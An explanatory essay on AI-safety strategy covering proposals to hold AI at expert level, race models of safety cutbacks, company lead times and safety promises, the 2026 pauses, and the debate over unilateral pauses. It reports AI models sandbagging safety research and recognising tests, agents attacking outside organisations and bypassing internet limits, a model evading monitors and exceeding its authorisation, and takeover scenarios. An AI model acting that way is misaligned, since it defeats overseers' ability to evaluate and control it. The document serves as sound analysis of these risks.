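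Kokotajlo replies more generally that if a hidden project with very few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in a few months without a deal. So anyone who thinks secret projects are very dangerous should be even more afraid of the current race. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to racing, but it doesn't show that the hold would last, because a way to reach superintelligence with few chips would also let a hidden project break the hold.

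### Stopping earlier, slowing down, or banning AI-run research

MIRI wants to stop advancing AI capabilities now. Its proposed agreement, also led by the US and China, would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of shutdown Plan S and considers it a serious alternative.

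A halt now would leave AI that is much easier to contain. But AI is not yet capable enough to help much with choosing research directions or judging whether a model is safe, so people would have to do most of that work themselves. MIRI's leaders accept this because they expect to need enhanced human minds anyway.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the halt would eventually fail, and the world would race again without knowing much more about how to align AI. He would reconsider if he were convinced that such agreements could last for decades. He also worries that a secret project would slowly catch up with the open projects that had halted.

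His team has some weak evidence from role-playing exercises. About ten of roughly 100 games began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one of them, the players restricted computing power without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress for several years. Then a new government removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Something similar happened in about two games. The players were guessing how governments would behave, but the games show how a hold can last for years without producing much research.

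One commenter suggested making a halt last by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. One of Plan A's authors replied that the idea might be at least as good as Plan A. But in a world with few chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 would give its owner a much greater advantage.

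Another approach is to slow AI development without choosing a capability level at which to stop. Dario Amodei called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, also asks for a slower pace with no fixed stopping point.

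Slowing down is easier to start than stopping, because nobody has to agree on which level is too dangerous. By the formula *w* × *a*/*c*, halving the speed of capabilities research doubles the alignment research done in the window. But AI still reaches the upper edge. If alignment turns out to need five times as long, doubling the time won't be enough, and people will have to agree on a stop after all.

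Governments could also ban AI from running AI research, which would weaken the software feedback loop. Suppose capabilities research would take two years to cross the window at the human pace, and AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research four times faster. Without a ban, the crossing takes about ten weeks and yields the equivalent of less than ten months of human-pace alignment research. Banning all AI-run research, including alignment, raises that to two years, while exempting alignment from the ban raises it to eight years.

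The exemption is therefore very valuable, but it would be hard to enforce, because alignment and capabilities research use much the same skills. Kokotajlo worries that a company could disguise work on a superintelligent AI as harmless alignment research, and that only an expert would notice. It would also be hard to tell whether AI is running a project or just helping a person run it.

A cruder rule would limit the share of computing power that companies use for research of any kind. Kokotajlo suggests 20%, with the rest used to serve customers. In Plan A, about half of AI chips would otherwise go to research. Based on the project's estimate of how computing power affects progress, cutting that share to 20% would roughly halve the speed. Inspectors could check this limit more easily than the purpose of an experiment, but alignment researchers would have to compete for the smaller share.

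### If the agreement breaks down

Arms control agreements have a mixed record. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that people should plan to finish what they need to do within a decade or two. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, asks whether governments would agree to the deal and enforce it, and how strong their incentives to cheat would be.

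A collapse could be worse than having no agreement, because Plan A lets countries keep building data centres. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder". The project's rule implies that a year's progress towards superintelligence would take about two months with ten times as many chips, and about ten days with 100 times as many.

Plan A proposes that if the deal between the US and China failed, the chips both sides had added since it began would be destroyed. Each new chip could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side could seize the other's without bombing its home territory.

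Davidson doubts that countries would actually destroy a rival's chips if it cheated. A country that did so would lose its own chips in return, and by then much of its economy might depend on them. Nuclear retaliation is different because a country facing a nuclear attack expects to lose its people whether or not it retaliates. A rival could therefore cheat and bet that nobody would respond.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge, and wants it to be, so that countries wouldn't destroy chips over an ordinary trade dispute. He expects them to do it only if they feared what their rival was building even more than the cost. The threat would probably deter an open bid to take over the world. It is less likely to stop a company that has persuaded most people that its superintelligence is probably safe. He admits that in this case other countries might just hope for the best.

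Davidson would restrict chips instead and allow more work on algorithms. If that deal collapsed, countries would have to build more data centres before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers Plan A because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than more copies of the current kind are. A safe method might also need ten times as much computing power, which developers would have only if they had kept building data centres.

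### Better algorithms and a level nobody can measure

Some commenters think researchers will find better algorithms whatever governments do. Plan A relies partly on publication to make finding them unprofitable. But according to a commenter who hosts a podcast, one of the plan's authors conceded that it would have to rely mainly on regulation.

Another commenter doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model subtly smarter. American regulators are busy with complaints about bias and the environment, and other companies have copied the method by the time the regulators raise it. A month later, there are signs that models trained this way may be more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade several other leaders to reverse the method's adoption.

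Halving the pace of algorithmic progress would not be enough for a ten-year hold. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year. At half that pace, ten years would still bring five years' worth of normal progress, a 243-fold improvement, so a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would need only about 400. Inspectors who could find large data centres might not find a project of that size. A long hold therefore needs much stronger limits on research than a short one.

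The plan also needs regulators who can tell when AI has reached the agreed level. The most likely failure, according to the plan, is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they believe it is safe. Models can recognise tests and underperform on purpose, and a top expert's ability isn't a single quantity that inspectors could measure. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is greatest early in the deal, when regulators have had the least time to learn.

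Publishing a safety case would let academics and rival companies challenge it, but would not settle what happens when they disagree. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could complain, bargain or threaten. Kokotajlo hopes this would become a more formal process. Until then, a country might block another country's dangerous model only if it was frightened enough to start a serious dispute.

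Governments could leave a margin by stopping AI capability growth well below the level they think is dangerous. AI would then be less helpful for alignment research, but a hold can make up for this by giving researchers more time, as long as the agreement lasts.

### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year it was delayed. If a misaligned one would kill everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, as long as it cut the chance of that outcome by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

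The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this kind of argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers the interests of existing people and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient might sensibly accept a high chance of dying in surgery, but would still wait a short time for a better surgeon. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

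This would stop at about the same point as Plan A, but usually not for a similar length of time. The biggest disagreement is over whether to count people who haven't been born yet. If they count, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a much longer delay.

Plan A would bring many of AI's benefits before superintelligence. Alexander hopes for cancer cures in 2035, and the scenario has the US economy growing by more than 80% a year from 2033. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a guess of 30% to 60%, which would still be far faster than anything in history. If expert-level AI could prevent half of all deaths, holding AI at that level would lead to half as many deaths as the simple calculation suggests. MIRI's proposal would halt AI earlier and so give up more of these benefits.

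Delay brings other dangers. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. He thinks the risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, while these other risks add up, so at some point waiting longer does more harm than good. He expects that point to come after decades, not centuries.

### How the chance of success grows with time

How long to hold depends on how quickly extra years raise the chance of solving alignment. Nobody has measured this relationship, so the table shows three invented versions of it, all assuming the same level of AI help. The figures in brackets allow for a 3% chance each year that the hold ends in disaster for any reason, including a collapse of the agreement.

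| What alignment needs | No hold | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly known kinds of engineering | 50% (50%) | 75% (73%) | 88% (80%) | 92% (68%) | 93% (37%) |
| Several discoveries, each building on the last | 10% (10%) | 12% (12%) | 20% (18%) | 70% (52%) | 90% (36%) |
| Thinkers better than any alive today | 2% (2%) | 2% (2%) | 3% (3%) | 5% (4%) | 40% (16%) |

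Of the lengths shown, three years is best in the top row, ten in the middle row and 30 in the bottom row. A hold should continue for as long as another year adds more to the chance of success than it adds to the danger. In the top row, the years between the third and the tenth each add only about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success. That is less than the share of people who die in a year, so Bostrom's argument would favour stopping earlier even if the hold were completely safe. In the middle row, the same years add about seven points each, so ending the hold after three years would lose most of its value.

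Chen and colleagues' agents found good fixes for ten known failures within days, which fits the top row, but those failures already had good tests. Kokotajlo's view is closer to the middle row. He thinks developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps redo whole training runs, because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. He says a few months are probably not enough, and he isn't sure a decade would be.

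The bottom row is closest to MIRI's position. One commenter who works on human enhancement thinks embryo editing is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up and learn the subject, so even 30 years might be too short. On this view, a ten-year hold would mostly postpone the failure, and a halt would make sense only if it could last for generations.

Better AI help makes every curve rise sooner, unless alignment research lacks something that AI below the window's upper edge can't supply. This is another reason for Plan A to stop at expert level. A decade might yield ten years' worth of research with AI that barely helps, but several hundred years' worth with AI that does most of the research.

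Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. He and his co-authors think there is only a 5% to 20% chance that the plan, or something like it, will happen. These are personal judgements. Someone who believed the top row would see much less reason to accept so much disruption.

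Governments wouldn't have to settle the argument before starting, because Plan A lets them extend the hold if alignment remains unsolved. They could learn how much each extra year helps as they went. But most of the benefit may come late. In the middle row, the first three years add only ten percentage points to the chance of success, and the next seven add 50. If research produced results slowly, people who had given up jobs, profits or military advantages for the hold would see little benefit at first, and they might end it just before it began to work.

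## Whether developers would spend the window on alignment

Even the people who proposed Plan A think such a deal is unlikely, so what happens in the window may depend on a few companies. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz describes the companies' working plan as fixing the known faults of current AI, then having that AI do the alignment research. He adds that the companies are terrified AI is moving too fast for them to manage even the fixes. Slowing down would help, but a company that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up.

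### Why rivals cut back on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

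A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a small cut in a team's safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the added danger balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

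If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own AI's flaws, but it gains as much as before from skimping on safety. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

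If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A runner-up that is behind by *Δ* can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's. Overtaking isn't worth the risk if the leader's safety level is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. With an enmity (*e*) of 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

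More rivals usually make the overall risk worse, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. When capability also matters much more than cutting corners, this effect can be large enough that adding teams lowers the overall risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%.

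Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if each team knows its own. But real companies, unlike the teams in the model, can make agreements, and they would need some shared measure of progress to agree on a pace. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against OpenAI's recent proposal, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*, to track progress by publishing how well its base models predict text.

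The model makes other strong assumptions, including that the first AI determines the whole outcome, so a team that comes second gets no prize of its own. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but some alignment research makes a product more useful. Teams in the model know exactly how much danger each cut in precautions adds, whereas real developers could be badly wrong about this even without rivals. Finally, the model includes nobody outside the race who rewards careful teams or punishes reckless ones.

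Anthropic's strategy depends on that last assumption being false. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic's speed also draws others into a race to superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

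### What a six-month lead could pay for

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It could stop capabilities research for five months and put all its AI labour into alignment, or it could continue capabilities research and put 10% of its AI labour into alignment. In the table, one unit of alignment work is what all the company's present AI labour could do in a month. Without a stop, AI becomes catastrophically dangerous in about 12 months. The figures assume that diverting 10% of AI labour slows capabilities research by 10%.

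| Choice | Alignment work | Lead left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for five months now | 5 units | 1 month |
| Give 10% for 12 months, with a constant amount of AI labour | 1.2 units | About 5 months |
| Give 10% for 12 months, with AI labour doubling every four months | 4 units | About 5 months |
| Stop for five months just before the upper edge, after the same doublings | 40 units | 1 month |

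Stopping now achieves only slightly more than a steady 10% if AI labour is growing fast. Stopping late achieves ten times as much as the steady 10%, but the company has to recognise the window's upper edge in time and keep its promise to stop there.

The company also has to keep the AI from being stolen during the stop. Christiano doubts that leading companies could do this. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano sees a good chance that a very powerful system, or the methods for building it, would leak if a company delayed deployment. If a theft ended the late stop after a month, the company would get eight units of work instead of 40. Christiano would rather pause progress on algorithms until companies have good enough security and alignment to continue.

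A steady 10% works better for slow research. Over 12 months, researchers could complete four rounds of a three-month experiment, but a five-month stop leaves time for only one. Ten times as many agents also seldom get ten times as much done. If they got only four times as much done, a steady 10% would yield three units in 12 months instead of 1.2. A company with a real lead should therefore probably combine a steady 10% with a stop.

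All these figures assume that AI is as useful for alignment as for other research. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If so, a tenth of a company's AI labour might produce less alignment research than the table suggests.

The lead may also be shorter than it looks. A rival that would take six months to catch up at its present pace would need only three if it doubled its speed, so a five-month stop would leave the company two months behind. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, expects this to make companies less willing to stop. Once AI does all AI research, a month's pause could let a rival get several months ahead. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

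CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment, but that this lead will probably be less than a month. The models released in November are consistent with a small lead. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61. Companies may have better models that they haven't released, so their true leads could be larger.

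### Plans for different amounts of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each needing less political will than the last. Its Plan A is similar to the AI 2040 scenario also called Plan A. The others cover what people might do if governments or companies will accept only a shorter delay.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
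|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Get what research they can from AI with limited computing power, and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
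| E | Almost nobody | Little or none | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his own judgements, but they imply that political will matters a great deal. By his estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A cuts the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where company leaders and staff matter most. If there were a 40% chance that the world ends up with Plan D, and staff could make that plan ten percentage points safer, they would cut the total risk by four points. Campaigners would have to shift about six percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A to do as much good. Which is easier depends on how open governments are to a deal, and that may have changed since he wrote in October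 2025.

In the worked example, the five-month stop is a version of Plan C. The steady 10% is closer to Plan D, though a small team may get less than that. If CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead, that lead is too short for Plan C. The leading companies could get more time by stopping together, since their lead would then be measured against the best company outside the agreement.

### What companies have promised

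OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment is the clearest test so far of whether a company will keep such a promise. Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI—but never delivered, sources say* (2024) that the company's alignment team had repeatedly failed to get the chips it asked for. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

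The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of today's total will be less than 1% of the total in three years. A promise meant to last through the window would need to cover a share of the company's computing power as it grows.

In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

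Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *AI #160* that the policy goes back on earlier promises.

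This is close to what the race model predicts, since the leader in that model can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. A company can defend such a rule by arguing that pausing alone does little good if a reckless rival continues. But if several roughly level companies adopt the same rule, none of them has to pause.

A promise about chips may also become less informative as AI does more of the research. The number of agents working on alignment, and the computing power they have for experiments, will matter increasingly. OpenAI's figure of three agent days for every human day covers the company's research in general, so it doesn't give either number for alignment.

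### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 after their agents attacked outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

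OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

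These decisions required sacrifices, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which a company with close rivals takes hardly any precautions. But the pauses were short. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and Google had released two new Gemini models. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the original Astra at evading some monitors, so OpenAI had not simply waited until its models were easier to oversee.

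OpenAI also didn't wait for clear evidence of safety before releasing the original Astra in September. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests.

The August pause was also mainly for security and safety testing. Better security widens the window, but a company can improve security without doing more alignment research. Even if OpenAI had put all its AI labour into alignment for those two weeks, it would have done only about half a unit of work on the scale used above, compared with five units for a five-month pause. Pausing for two weeks after a frightening incident is weak evidence that a company would pause for five months without one.

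Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as claiming that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is sometimes true, but points out that at other times Anthropic has put its business first or had no real choice.

Outsiders may soon be better able to check such claims. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI will also admit at least some. If companies show evaluators how they use their agents and chips, the evaluators could measure how much of that use goes to alignment.

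### Whether a careful company should stop alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* started a dispute. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to mean the view that companies worried about AI takeover should stop even if their rivals continue, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI on their own.

Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His Plan C covers everything people might do without one, so it is broader than Greenblatt's. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises how Plan C is supposed to work:

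1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and build as large a lead as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause together.
3. They concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander mainly argues that a global pause probably won't happen, so people need another way to protect their chances of avoiding catastrophe. He says that if the most careful companies stop now, the least careful will reach dangerous capabilities first. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a very well-executed Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working.

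In his reply, Mowshowitz accepts that people need a fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that if every careful company stopped, Plan C would be in serious trouble. But he thinks a smaller step, such as a few employees resigning and explaining why, might help both plans, because it raises public concern and makes a pause more likely. He rejects the argument that building a dangerous AI is acceptable because someone else would build it anyway.

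Whether a careful company should stop alone depends on how much safer it makes the race. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause if the company stays in the race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with a pause and 40% without one, so the total risk is 37%. If the company's departure raised the risk without a pause to 50%, stopping would be worthwhile only if it also raised the chance of a pause to about 33%. If its departure raised the risk only to 42%, a 16% chance of a pause would be enough. And if its departure made the race safer by slowing the other companies down, the company should stop even if that didn't make a pause more likely.

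These figures depend on whether the window exists. If careful researchers can solve alignment with a few months of help from expert-level AI, who leads matters a great deal. If AI becomes too dangerous before it can do the decisive research, as Yudkowsky expects, a careful leader has almost no advantage over a careless one. Alexander's 90% therefore assumes both that the window exists and that a company's lead is long enough to use it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was wild to think a company could solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months.

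Mowshowitz is less sure than either of them. He thinks it is possible to succeed under Plan C, which would mean combining ordinary fixes until AI can take over alignment research, but he doubts that the companies could carry it out even if the methods worked. He also warns that people might have no good plan for what to do with an aligned superintelligence.

Buterin objects to Plan C because any company could use the same reasoning. If each one believes it is the careful company that needs to win, they end up in the race they all say they fear. This is a serious problem for step 2, which requires companies that have spent years trying to beat one another to trust one another to stop.

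*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. He doesn't think the better side should surrender if that happens. He compares stopping alone to Ukraine giving up its war, or to a country destroying its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace prefers a different comparison, in which drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that discovered both plots would stop the citizens too.

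Alexander's comparisons fit AI that its owner can control, because a weapon can protect the side that has it. Pace's comparisons better fit AI above the window's upper edge, which endangers everyone whatever its owner intends. So Plan C depends on the careful companies stopping before that edge, and they would have to judge where it is while under pressure to continue.

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks too extreme a version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces a pause in capabilities research, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if their rivals do. Irving doubts that such promises would be any easier to get, because a company would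 have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

A company with a six-month lead would lose fairly little from a conditional pause. It could stop for a month to do alignment research and still be about five months ahead if no rival joined. A company with a lead of under a month would fall behind unless its rivals joined within weeks.
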